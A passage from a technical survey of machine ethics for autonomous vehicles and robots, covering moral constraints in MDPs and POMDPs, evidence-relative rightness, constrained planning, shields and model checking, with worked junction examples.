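Continuing passes the Golden Rule test even with a tolerance of 0, because it leaves the waiting driver no worse off. The formula compares the driver's situation before and after the action but does not count the step spent waiting. The formal Golden Rule therefore forbids harming people but does not require helping them, which is narrower than treating others as one would want to be treated. Continuing scores 2 points lower than letting the driver in on the utilitarian test, so it passes that test only if $\tau$ is at least 2.

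The two principles also differ when an action helps some people and harms others. Suppose continuing makes three drivers better off by 1 point each and a fourth worse off by 2.5, while waiting changes nothing. Continuing raises the total by 0.5, so it is better than waiting under the utilitarian principle. Under the Golden Rule, continuing is acceptable only if the tolerance is at least 2.5.

Nashed and colleagues keep the moral constraint linear by testing each action in advance and setting the count of every failing action to zero. Svegliato and colleagues had expected that utilitarianism might need nonlinear constraints. With two actions, 100 states for the agent, and four other drivers with 100 states each, testing actions against the Golden Rule could take up to about 2.4 billion calculations by Nashed and colleagues' formula. In practice, they generated policies for models of about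 that size in under a second, because most transitions have zero probability and the program can skip them.

A correspondence function, like a belief, assigns probabilities to something the agent may not see, but it is a fixed table, whereas a belief changes with the evidence. When the other driver starts to slow down, the table gives different probabilities only if the designer has included that slowing in the agent's own state.

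### Lane-merging results

Nashed and colleagues tested these principles on a model of two lanes merging at roadworks. Cars in one lane have right of way and can either continue or let in a car from the other lane. Every car loses one point for each time step before it merges. The results are for queues of up to two cars in each lane. Without a moral constraint, the automated car always continues.

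| Principle | No permissible policy | Always allow | Depends on the state | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | $\tau$ below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with a risk of accidents | below 0.50 | never | never | 0.50 and above |

The tolerances in different rows are not directly comparable, because the utilitarian tolerance applies to a total over all the other drivers and the Golden Rule's applies to each driver separately. The utilitarian total also leaves out the automated car, since the moral community in this model consists of the other vehicles. Classical act utilitarianism would count the car's passengers as well, so leaving them out removes one reason to continue.

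The utilitarian principle always has a solution, because some action gives the highest total utility, though that action may be very bad for one person. The Golden Rule may have no solution, and here it has none when the model includes a probability of causing an accident in some states. Nashed and colleagues consider this an advantage, because developers then have to ask whether an automated system is appropriate at all. This helps only if developers discover the failure before the car is on the road. A moving car has to do something even if every available action breaks the rule, so developers need to specify a fallback.

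In the accident version, raising the tolerance $\tau$ slightly past 0.5 takes the system from having no permissible policy to always continuing. No value of $\tau$ gives a cautious policy that allows others in where the risk is high. A developer who raised $\tau$ until the program returned a solution would get the same behaviour as with no moral constraint.

Nashed and colleagues also found that the price of morality can stay the same while the policy changes. Under act utilitarianism, a higher tolerance sometimes let the car do better in some states without affecting the state with the largest loss. The price of morality, $\psi$, measures only that largest loss, so it did not change.

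The ablation tests show how much the principles depend on the models of other drivers. Nashed and colleagues replaced the correspondence functions, the impact functions or both with uninformative versions that treat every possibility as equally likely. With uninformative correspondence functions, the Golden Rule, which originally had a solution at every tolerance, had none below 60. For act utilitarianism, the tolerance at which the car always continued rose from 3.80 to 23.43.

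With uninformative impact functions, both principles let the car continue in every state, even at a tolerance of 0. The model predicted the same consequences for other drivers whatever the car did, so the moral test could not distinguish continuing from allowing. This error is more dangerous than poor correspondence functions, which left the Golden Rule without a solution. A developer would notice a missing solution, but might not notice that a car which passed its moral test was behaving exactly like the amoral one. A developer can check for this by removing the constraint and seeing whether the policy changes. If it doesn't, the constraint may be unnecessary, or the impact functions may be wrong.

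### Ignoring right of way on purpose

Nashed and colleagues' third principle uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people judge arrangements as if they did not know their own position. The designer chooses which state factors to put behind the veil. The principle then requires

$$\lvert V^{\pi}(s)-V_i(s_i)\rvert\le\tau$$

whenever the agent's state $s$ and another person's state $s_i$ agree on every factor outside the veil. Nashed and colleagues suggest right of way as a possible veiled factor. In their experiments, one veil covers the lane a car is in, which determines whether it has right of way.

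A veil of ignorance is different from uncertainty about who has right of way. Behind the veil, the car still has this information, and its policy can depend on it. The information is left out only of the moral test, which compares the car with drivers who have priority and with drivers who don't. The test requires no probabilities, and observing the other driver cannot affect it. When right of way is hidden, the car's policy can depend only on a belief about who has it, and observing the other driver can improve the car's decision.

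Confusing a veil with real uncertainty would cause errors. If a designer tried to create a veil by fixing the car's belief in "mine" at 0.5, the car would yield under the junction example's original rewards even when a sign showed that it had priority. If a designer instead tried to represent real uncertainty by putting right of way behind a veil, the policy could still use a fact that the car does not have.

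Veiling right of way can also conflict with the law. In the version of the junction with a sign, if other drivers obey the law, having priority is worth 10 to them and not having it is worth 0. With right of way behind the veil, the car's value in each position must be within $\tau$ of both numbers, so no policy passes if $\tau$ is below 5. At a tolerance of 6, the car's value must be between 4 and 6 in both positions, so it has to yield about half the time when it has priority and take the other driver's turn at least four times in seven when it doesn't. A policy of following the law passes only if $\tau$ is at least 10.

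People behind Rawls's veil would have good reason to accept a priority rule, because it prevents collisions and each could expect to benefit from it in some encounters. But the formal principle compares values in particular states, and a priority rule always favours someone in any single encounter. Right of way may therefore be a poor choice of factor to place behind the veil when the law assigns it fairly.

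In the lane-merging tests, the veil had an all-or-nothing effect. With the lane veiled, no policy passed below a tolerance of 1.69, and above it the car always continued. The threshold was 1.50 when the veil covered whether the car was moving, and 1.78 when it covered both factors. (Nashed and colleagues list only policies that do not choose at random.)

This pattern follows from the solution method. The veil uses a different form of the linear programme, which solves for the values of states instead of counts of actions. Each state's value must be at least as high as any available action would make it, so no solution can have lower values than the amoral policy. If the amoral values already satisfy the veil's limits, the programme returns the amoral policy. If any of them is too high, there is no solution.

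If the other drivers' values also come from the amoral policy, as in Nashed and colleagues' worked example, 1.69 is the largest advantage that one lane gives a selfish driver over the other. The programme can detect that advantage but cannot make the car give up any of it. A version that used action counts could search over less selfish policies, but the values in the veil condition would be harder to write as linear constraints.

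### Later extensions

These experiments all use fully observable MDPs, but Svegliato and colleagues note that the task model could be a POMDP. According to dblp's bibliography page *Stuart Russell 0001*, Lu, Svegliato, Nashed, Zilberstein and Russell published *Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems under Partial Observability* at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024.

*Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs* (Bramblett and Srivastava, 2024) covers users' requirements more generally. Users express constraints and preferences through questions about the agent's belief, with adjustable parameters. Bramblett and Srivastava prove that the expected cost is piecewise constant in those parameters, so it stays the same over a range of settings and then jumps, much as the car's behaviour did when the penalty $L$ passed 7.

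In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) study when an agent should depart from a task a user has given it. They compare an amoral agent with four that can depart from the task on moral grounds. The first is utilitarian, and the second follows deontic constraints, which are rules about what is obligatory or forbidden. The third combines the two approaches. The fourth, a "dutiful" agent, also combines them but tries to preserve its commitment to the task. The third and fourth behave substantially differently, although they share the same moral foundations.

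An ethically compliant system maximises task reward within its constraints, but it does not have to achieve any minimum reward. The car with an exemplar who always yields is realizable, but it never crosses the junction while another car is there. To rule this out, developers have to add a minimum level of task performance as a further constraint, which may leave no permissible policy.

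## Applying moral constraints when the relevant fact is uncertain

If a sign shows who has right of way, a car can obey the rule "never go when the other driver has right of way". At an unmarked junction, a car that has detected the other driver slowing twice has a belief of 0.877 that it has right of way. Whether it may go depends on whether the rule concerns who actually has right of way or what the car's evidence supports.

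### Facts, beliefs and evidence

*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) begins with a similar case. A driver approaches a familiar junction in the middle of the night, when other cars are rare. Speeding through would get the driver home in time to send an email that could save many people a lot of money, but it carries a small chance of a fatal crash with an unseen car. Mason asks whether speeding through is permissible, and whether it matters if the road is in fact empty.

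The standard example in this debate comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose that B is the cure. Philosophers give three kinds of answer to what she should do:

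- On the fact-relative view, or objectivism, the right act is the one that would actually have the best results, so Jill should prescribe B.
- On the belief-relative view, or subjectivism, the answer depends on what Jill actually believes.
- On the evidence-relative view, or prospectivism, the right act is the one it would be rational to choose given what she can know, so she should prescribe A.

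Jackson thinks it is clear that Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that A is not the best drug. Stopping to look at the junction has the same structure. The best action is to go at once if right of way is "mine" and to yield at once if it is "theirs". Looking is never best given the facts, but it is the best choice when the driver assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. A constraint that allowed only the objectively best action would therefore forbid looking. Designers who want a fact-relative constraint need a narrower one, such as a ban on taking the other driver's turn.

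Fred Feldman defends objectivism in a case like Jackson's, insisting that the right treatment is the one that would actually be best. Andrić (2013) considers eight ways in which an objectivist might license drug A without calling it right. Zimmerman rejects both the objective and the subjective view of obligation in favour of a third. Another reply is that "right" has several senses. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that B would have been right, while John can say that she was right to prescribe A. Mason has some sympathy with this reply but still argues that the evidence-relative view is the best account of moral rightness.

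Jackson defends that view partly because a moral theory should guide action, and Jill cannot act on a fact she doesn't have. Mason doubts that this settles the matter, because telling people to do what a reasonable person would do doesn't help those who can't work out what that is. Holly Smith's example of another doctor, Harry, illustrates the difficulty. Harry has three treatments that might work, and he knows the worst result of each but none of the probabilities. A colleague tells him that the treatment with the mildest worst result is not the evidence-relative best, so he has no way to choose.

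A designer with only rough figures has a similar problem. If drivers with priority slow with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, then after the car observes slowing twice, the risk that right of way is "theirs" is between 5.9% and 20%. The designer has to decide which figure to use before applying a 10% limit to determine whether the car may go.

Mason's own version of the evidence-relative view requires reasonable beliefs, reasonable probability estimates and a reasonable understanding of value. One problem with relying on actual beliefs is that they could be crazy. A car's beliefs could also come from a bad model, such as one that treats two observations of the same driver as independent even though the driver never changes behaviour. After seeing the driver slow twice, the car would calculate a 12.3% risk of taking that driver's turn, when the evidence supports 27.3%. With a 15% limit,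 the car would be allowed to go based on its own belief but not based on the evidence.

These views correspond to different formal constraints:

| What matters | Constraint at the junction |
|---|---|
| The facts | Forbid going when right of way is "theirs", or limit how often it happens |
| The car's belief | Whenever the car acts, limit the probability of "theirs" under its own belief |
| The evidence | Use the same limit, with a belief from an observation model that the designers have tested |

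On the road, the car can apply only its own belief. The designers, however, can compare that belief with data beforehand, so it seems fair to hold them to the evidence-relative standard. (Hypothetical retrospection belongs with this standard too, because it counts an outcome against a policy only if another policy had better prospects beforehand.)

### Three risks from one policy

The best plan in the junction example goes only after the car has seen the other driver slow twice. "The risk of taking the other driver's turn" under this plan can mean three different numbers:

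| Risk | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Per junction | 0.5 × 0.3² | 4.5% |
| At the moment of going | 0.045 / (0.32 + 0.045) | 12.3% |
| For a driver who has right of way | 0.3² | 9% |

This plan meets a limit of 5% per junction but exceeds a limit of 10% per decision to go. The per-junction figure is the lowest because its denominator includes the 63.5% of encounters in which the car yields and wrongs nobody.

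If the car were forbidden to go whenever there was any chance of taking the other driver's turn, it would yield forever at every junction. Drivers with priority sometimes slow down, so no number of observations can rule out "theirs". Even if the car could see the other driver slow ten times, the probability of "theirs" would still be about 0.005%. Limits above zero can have the same effect. In the model where the other driver has a lasting intention, the car's belief in "mine" never exceeds 0.778, so a car with a 10% limit per decision would never go.

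The choice of figure also affects who bears the risk. Suppose the car drives mainly on roads where right of way is "mine" in 96% of encounters. Under the original rewards, its best plan is to yield only if the other driver keeps their speed on both looks. The car then takes the other driver's turn at 2.0% of junctions and is wrong 2.2% of the times it goes, both well within the limits. But it takes the turn of 51% of the drivers who have priority, which the two averages don't show because these drivers are few.

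A designer can protect drivers who have priority by setting the per-junction limit to the acceptable risk for each of them, multiplied by their share of encounters. If the acceptable risk is 10%, the per-junction limit is 5% when these drivers make up half of encounters and 0.4% when they make up 4%.

Even this figure is an average over different people. In the model with intention, the car following the original plan takes the turn of 81% of drivers who have priority but intend to wait, and of 1% of those who have priority and intend to go. If the drivers who intend to wait are giving up their turn willingly, they have little to complain about, but if they are just careful, the car is exploiting their caution. Mason notes that when risks fall disproportionately on one person or group, making the worst outcome as good as possible may be more appropriate than maximising expected value.

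### Why the linear programme does not carry over

When states are visible, a linear programme over occupancy measures can find the best policy that satisfies a moral constraint. If the same programme treated hidden right of way as a visible state, its policy would be to go whenever right of way is "mine" and yield whenever it is "theirs", for an average reward of 5. The car can't follow this policy because it doesn't know who has right of way.

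One repair is to require the same behaviour in states that the car cannot tell apart:

$$\frac{\mu(\text{mine},\text{go})}{\sum_a\mu(\text{mine},a)}=\frac{\mu(\text{theirs},\text{go})}{\sum_a\mu(\text{theirs},a)}$$

This is a condition on ratios of unknowns, so in general the programme is no longer linear. The other fix, counting actions at beliefs instead of states, keeps the programme linear, and the junction example has only six beliefs. But in larger problems the number of reachable beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and without a time limit it can be infinite.

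### Limits on expected cost

A constrained POMDP gives each action a cost as well as a reward and limits the expected total cost from the starting belief $b_0$:

$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C^\pi(b_0)\le\hat c$$

$V_R^\pi$ is the expected total reward, $V_C^\pi$ is the expected total cost and $\hat c$ is the limit. If taking the other driver's turn at the junction has a cost of 1, the expected cost equals the per-junction risk, so the best plan has an expected cost of 0.045.

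Many planners solve such problems by turning the limit into a penalty. They subtract $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and find the best policy, then raise $\lambda$ if that policy exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise. With a 3% limit at the junction and the original rewards, the best plan is worth $0.5625-0.045\lambda$, which is better than yielding only if $\lambda$ is below 12.5. The car breaks the limit when $\lambda$ is below 12.5 and always yields when it is above, so $\lambda$ keeps moving back and forth across that value.

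The optimal policy is for the car to choose at random, following the plan with probability 2/3 and otherwise yielding immediately. This policy has a risk of exactly 3% and an average reward of 0.375. Without random choice, the best policy is always to yield, which has an average reward of 0.

This is morally awkward, because two drivers in identical circumstances get different treatment for no reason that concerns either of them. The lottery here serves only to use up an allowance for wrongdoing, whereas a lottery that settles equal claims can be fair. Some work in machine ethics avoids the issue by considering only deterministic policies, as Nashed and colleagues did in their lane-merging tests. Doing that at the junction would mean giving up the 0.375.

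The method also has a practical drawback. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) point out in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* that planners of this kind guarantee that the limit is met only once the repeated adjustments have converged, which in theory takes infinite time. A car that had to act earlier might follow the 4.5% plan despite a 3% limit.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows how much hidden state can reduce performance under a cost limit. It compares three reference policies in a grid world with noisy observations and a cost limit of about 0.692:

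| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, with the limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Hidden state, without the limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Visible state, with the limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |

The limit lowers the reward by 12% when the state is hidden. Making the state visible would raise the reward by more than removing the limit would, and without the extra cost. If a moral constraint makes a machine perform badly, improving the machine's sensors may therefore be a better remedy than loosening the constraint.

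### An ethical risk cost for driving

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use an expected-cost limit to train a simulated car called EthicAR. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, which depends on the speeds, the masses and the angle of impact. The ethical cost is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$J=\omega_BJ_B+\omega_EJ_E+\omega_MJ_M$$

$J_B$ is the average risk across all road users, $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, and $J_M$ depends on the worst possible harm, whatever its probability. Suppose one manoeuvre gives two people risks of 0.02 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.08. The first has a lower average risk (0.06 against 0.065) but a larger difference between the two people (0.08 against 0.03). If $J_B$ and $J_E$ have equal weights and the worst possible harms are equal, the second manoeuvre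 has the lower cost.

Li and Okhrin trained the car on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a "selfish" version whose cost covers only the car's own risk. These are the average risks at the strictest limit, 0.6:

| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
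| Ethical cost with a limit, without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Prioritised replay makes the car learn more often from rare, dangerous moments. Without it, the limit worked no better than a penalty at this setting, so the results don't show that a constraint is better by itself. Li and Okhrin also conclude that the car itself was safer when it took others' safety into account than when it was selfish. That holds at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the selfish car's risk to itself was lower (0.025 against 0.031).

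A limit of 0.6 is harder to interpret than "at most one encounter in ten" because it applies to a discounted sum of weighted terms. It is also a limit on an average. The reported spread of EthicAR's risk to others (±0.074) is as large as the average (0.071), so some situations were probably much more dangerous than the average.

The ethical cost leaves out right of way. In one test, the automated car and an oncoming car are both about to turn left. Li and Okhrin say that the automated car technically has priority, but all versions of it yield for safety. The version without an ethical cost still comes within 0.4 seconds of a collision, while EthicAR keeps the risk lowest. Because the ethical cost counts only possible collisions, going ahead of a driver who had right of way but braked early would add little to it.

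The study also assumes reliable perception of other road users. EthicAR handles incomplete information through a neural network with memory of earlier observations, so engineers have no explicit probability to inspect or limit.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything in a forbidden set $\mathcal F$ ever happens:

$$P_\pi\big((s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal F\ \text{for some } t\mid b_0\big)\le\Delta$$

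At a single junction this is the same as the expected-cost limit, because the car can take the other driver's turn only once. Over a trip with 20 such junctions, the best plan takes another driver's turn 0.9 times on average, and the probability of doing so at least once is $1-0.955^{20}$, about 60%. To keep that probability below 5%, the risk at each junction would have to be below about 0.26%.

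A chance constraint has the opposite weakness to an expected-cost limit, since it does not count how many wrongs occur. A car that takes other drivers' turns ten times on one trip in a hundred has a 1% chance of failure per trip, the same as if it took only one turn on that trip. Once the car has taken one driver's turn, taking another's on the same trip does not affect the constraint.

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate a policy's value and its probability of failure from a belief. A tree search then chooses among actions whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold. The threshold starts at the designer's target and adapts during the search, rising when estimated risks exceed it and falling when they don't. The table shows failure rates over 100 runs.

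| Task | Target | ConstrainedZero | Without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position from noisy observations | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5% | 69% |

Surprisingly, a fixed limit was much less safe. This is probably because when every action's estimated risk is above the limit, the search formula scores them all zero, so a slightly risky action gets the same score as a disastrous one. The adaptive threshold always leaves at least one action available.

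Letting the planner adapt its limit is useful in engineering but questionable in ethics, because the planner can relax a moral limit without anyone deciding that it should. Developers could at least have the software record every time it exceeds the target. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the limit may cause the planner to deviate from the target when it uses approximations. The test is also too small to confirm a 1% failure rate, since a system with a true rate of 3% would have about a one-in-five chance of failing at most once in 100 runs.

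### Limits at every belief

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong when a limit applies only at the start. In its example, a rover can drive through tunnel A, which is rocky with probability 0.5, or tunnel B, which has no rocks. Rocks cause 10 units of wheel damage, and the expected damage must not exceed 5 units. The rover's sensor reports the terrain correctly with probability 0.8.

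Suppose the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A. The expected cost of entering is now 8, but the optimal policy is still to enter, because the expected cost is only 2 in the 50% of cases where the sensor indicates no rocks. The average from the start is 5, which meets the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In moral terms, it amounts to excusing a serious wrong to one person on the grounds that others would have faced a low risk.

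Their remedy is to apply the limit after every history $h_t$ of actions and observations:

$$W(h_t)+\gamma^tV_C^\pi(b_t)\le\hat c$$

$W(h_t)$ is the expected cost of what the agent has already done, and the other term is the expected cost still to come. At the junction, the best plan's expected cost is 0.045 before the first observation, 0.082 after the car detects the other driver slowing once, and 0.123 after it detects the driver slowing again. At the last step the plan exceeds a limit of 0.10 and is rejected, as it should be under a 10% limit per decision.

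Ho and colleagues prove that, with this kind of limit, if any policy meets the limit, there is an optimal policy that doesn't choose at random. Tossing a coin to decide whether to go doesn't help the car, because the history includes the car's actions. If the car goes after the toss, its expected cost to date becomes 0.123, which breaks the limit for that history.

On six test problems, their algorithm never broke the limit in this sense, while a standard algorithm for constrained POMDPs broke it in 36% to 75% of runs. Respecting the limit usually lowered the reward, for example from 1.61 to 1.03 in a version of the tunnel problem. Letting the standard algorithm replan at every step did not reliably prevent violations, and on one problem the violation rate rose from 51% to 78%.

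The new algorithm may never finish on some problems, and it was slow on larger ones. On one problem where the limit was too loose to have any effect, the algorithm guaranteed a reward of only 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for the standard algorithm. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) instead adapts the faster penalty method, giving each history in the search tree its own $\lambda$ and subtracting the cost of each action from the remaining allowance.

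When one limit covers a whole trip, subtracting what earlier actions used makes a driver's protection depend on when the car meets them, which is morally odd. With a limit of 0.15 and no discounting, going once at the junction uses 0.123. The remaining 0.027 is too little to go at a second junction on the same evidence, so the second driver gets more protection than the first. If each driver has a separate claim not to lose their turn, the limit should reset at every junction.

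Averaging the cost over a single belief can also hide a small chance of something terrible. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces the expected cost with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the states the agent considers possible. Suppose one action always has a cost of 1, and another has a 1% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise none. Both have an expected cost of 1, but with $\alpha$ = 5%, the CVaR is 1 for the first action and 20 for the second.

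For a wrong that either happens or doesn't, CVaR adds little to a limit on probability. If the wrong has a loss of 1 and a probability of $p$, its CVaR is $p/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting this to 0.5 with $\alpha=0.2$ is the same as limiting the probability to 10%. CVaR is more useful when the possible harms differ greatly in size, as when a risky turn might delay one person or kill another.

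### Shields under partial observability

A shield applies a limit by removing actions. With a risk tolerance $\tau$, the permitted actions at belief $b$ are

$$A_\tau(b)=\Big\{a:\sum_{s:(s,a)\in\mathcal F}b(s)\le\tau\Big\}$$

where the sum is the probability that the action is forbidden. At the junction, a shield with a 10% tolerance blocks going even after the car has seen the other driver slow twice.

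The average reward depends on whether the planner takes the shield into account. If it doesn't, the car looks, sees the other driver slow and looks again, and only then does the shield stop it from going. The car therefore yields in every encounter but still incurs the penalty for looking, so its average reward is −0.39. If the planner does take the shield into account, the car yields immediately and gets 0. Zhitnikov and Indelman make this criticism of earlier shields for POMDPs, where planning includes forbidden actions in one way or another.

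Their own planner removes unsafe actions from the search tree, along with those actions' contribution to the estimated values. The remaining actions all pass the safety test, so the planner can stop at any time and return one of them. They report that even a very short search produced much safer actions than the baseline method.

This guarantee covers only the part of the tree that the planner has explored. As with DESPOT, a small sample may include no driver who has priority but slows twice. A plan to proceed after seeing the other driver slow twice would then pass even a zero-tolerance test.

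### Reason-based shields and uncertain labels

The shields described so far forbid a fixed set of actions in each state. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a shield that uses moral reasons to determine which actions are forbidden. Their example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If the robot crosses while people are standing on the bridge, it will push them into the water, and people in the water drown if nobody helps them.

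Each state has labels for the morally relevant facts, such as "person on bridge" and "person drowning". The robot has default rules, a formalism from the philosopher John Horty, which apply unless a higher-priority rule defeats them. In the example, one rule says to wait if someone is on the bridge, and another says to rescue anyone who is drowning. Rescue has priority. The shield is constructed in four steps:

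1. The software reads the labels of the current state and finds the rules that apply.
2. It checks whether any single next action is compatible with all of them.
3. If not, higher-priority rules defeat the rules they conflict with.
4. The robot may then take only actions that fit the remaining obligations.

If the priorities leave several incompatible sets of obligations, the robot picks one set at random. This is easier to defend than the lottery at the junction, because neither of the conflicting reasons takes priority over the other. When the robot acts wrongly, a "moral judge", who may be a person, tells it what it should have done and why, and the robot updates its rules.

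Baum and colleagues leave evaluation to later work. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes the first implementation, which uses a shield to enforce the ban on pushing people and a separately trained network for rescues. Initial tests in simulated bridge worlds showed that the robot could learn its duties from feedback and act on them. Dargasz also discusses the criticism that such a framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

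That criticism becomes serious when the labels are only probable. Suppose fog leaves the robot 95% sure that someone is on the bridge and, independently, 10% sure that someone is drowning beyond it. If any positive probability activates a rule, both rules apply and the rescue rule takes priority. The robot then pushes someone who is almost certainly there into the water for a 10% chance of saving someone else. If a rule needs a probability above 50%, the robot waits, which seems right. But it would also carry on delivering its package, rather than attempt a rescue, when the bridge is empty and there is a 45% chance that someone is drowning.

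A better method is to run the shield on every possible state and add up the probabilities of the states in which it forbids an action:

$$q(a\mid b)=\sum_s b(s)\,\mathbf 1[a\ \text{is forbidden in}\ s]$$

In the fog, crossing is forbidden only if someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Waiting is forbidden whenever someone is drowning, which has a probability of 0.1. A shield with a tolerance of 0.15 would make the robot wait. But if someone is certainly on the bridge and someone is drowning with probability 0.5, crossing and waiting each have a 0.5 probability of being forbidden, so the shield blocks both. The method also counts every breach equally, so failing to save a life counts the same as a brief failure to wait.

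It can also block the most sensible action. The robot might walk along the bank for a clearer view, but if that counts as neither waiting nor rescuing, it is forbidden in every state where a duty applies, and in the fog those states have a total probability of 0.955. Like prescribing drug A in Jackson's case, walking along the bank may be the best choice even though it would never be the best if all the facts were known. To permit it, designers could add a higher-priority rule that depends on the robot's belief, such as "if there is a real chance that someone is drowning but it is unclear, go and check".

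## Verifying the model and the policy

The best plan in the junction example takes the other driver's turn at 4.5% of junctions. A designer who promises to keep that figure below 5% can still fail in three ways, each of which needs its own check. The policy may exceed the limit even in the designer's own model, real drivers may not behave as the model predicts, or the limit may not express what the people who set it wanted.

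| What to check | Procedure | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy meets the constraint in the model | Model checking or simulation | A calculated probability, or bounds on one |
| The model fits the world | Field counts, worst-case analysis, monitoring, scenario tests | Labelled encounters with error margins |
| The constraint says what its authors meant | An ethics assurance case and reviews with affected people | A written argument, with objections and replies |

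Passing one check is no evidence that the others would pass. For example, the calculation behind the 4.5% would still be correct if drivers changed their habits and the model no longer described them accurately.

### Model checking

A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates how likely a formally described system is to meet a requirement. PRISM and Storm are two widely used ones, and both accept POMDPs. The user writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for what happens over time. At the junction, it is

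$$P_{\le 0.05}\,[\,F\ \text{crossed out of turn}\,]$$

where $F$ means "at some point". The formula requires the probability of ever crossing out of turn to be at most 5%.

The calculation is simplest for a finite-memory policy, which distinguishes only a fixed number of situations in the past. Until it decides to yield, the best plan needs three: the car has seen the other driver slow zero, one or two times. Once the tool combines this policy with the POMDP, there are no choices left, only probabilities. Let $x_n$ be the probability that the car eventually crosses out of turn if right of way is "theirs" and it has seen the driver slow $n$ times. Then

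$$x_2=1,\qquad x_1=0.3\,x_2,\qquad x_0=0.3\,x_1=0.09$$

Right of way is "theirs" in half of encounters, so the overall probability is 0.045 and the policy passes. The same method applies to a realistic model, which may produce millions of such equations. To check a limit on each decision to go, the user also asks for the probability of going at all and divides the overall probability by it.

POMCP and DESPOT don't produce a policy in this form, because they search again at every step. Engineers could record the planner's choice after every possible history and check the resulting table. This is easy for the junction but infeasible for city traffic, where they have to rely on simulated runs instead. If the true rate is 4.5%, they need about 4,650 runs to show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%.

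### Bounds on what any policy can do

A designer may also want to know how well the best possible policy could do. Suppose a decision is correct if the car goes when right of way is "mine" and yields when it is "theirs". A car that gets two looks and cannot see the hidden state can decide correctly with probability at most 0.775. A checker that let the policy see the hidden state would instead give a probability of 1.

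No algorithm can calculate this kind of optimum for every POMDP that has no time limit, so the tools calculate bounds. The value of any particular policy is a lower bound on the optimum. For example, a car that looks once and goes if the other driver slows decides correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, so the best policy must do at least that well.

PRISM computes an upper bound by calculating values at a grid of beliefs and interpolating between them. The true values never lie above the interpolated ones. With grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1, the upper bound at the junction is 0.875. Storm explores the reachable beliefs up to a chosen size and puts bounds on the values of the beliefs it leaves unexplored.

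If the highest achievable probability of a correct decision is between 0.75 and 0.875, we can't tell whether any policy can decide correctly 80% of the time. Adding grid points at 0.222 and 0.727, the beliefs after one look, lowers the upper bound to 0.775, which shows that no policy can. Bounds on a policy's risk can be checked against a limit in the same way. If the limit is 5%, an upper bound of 4.8% shows that the policy meets it, and a lower bound of 5.2% shows that it doesn't. If the bounds are 4% and 6%, the tool has to tighten them further.

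### Verifying what an agent does with its beliefs

Other work verifies belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs whose beliefs have no probabilities. Such an agent stores statements it takes to be true, its goals, and the plans it has committed to. Each plan lists the beliefs under which it applies. The model checker runs the program on every combination of inputs that the environment model allows and searches for a run that breaks the requirement.

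Dennis and colleagues verified ethical choices in this way for an agent controlling an unmanned aircraft. According to *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, the agent knew the Rules of the Air but chose the most ethical plan available, with requirements that put human life above those rules. Alves and colleagues had also formalised some of the rules for road junctions and used model checking to verify a driving agent against them.

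Alves and colleagues later proposed adding a separate ethical agent that advises the driving agent. It gives 10 points for keeping other road users safe, 10 for keeping passengers safe and 9 for obeying the traffic rules, with small deductions for damage. In one example, the car has a green light and a pedestrian hurries across. Protecting the pedestrian scores 10 and obeying the rules scores 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking. The other example adds a car behind. Two plans now score 10 each, and the agent tells the human driver to take over. Alves and colleagues only described the ethical agent's design and left its implementation and verification to later work.

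The paper uses "uncertainty" to mean a tie between values, not doubt about the facts. The agent receives the green light, the pedestrian and the car behind as facts, and right of way follows from these and the programmed rules. At an unmarked junction, another component would have to report whether the agent has right of way before the verified part of the program could begin.

Designers also have to decide what the agent may do when it has no belief either way. Two natural requirements give different answers:

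$$G\,(\text{believes theirs}\rightarrow\text{does not go})$$

$$G\,(\text{goes}\rightarrow\text{believes mine})$$

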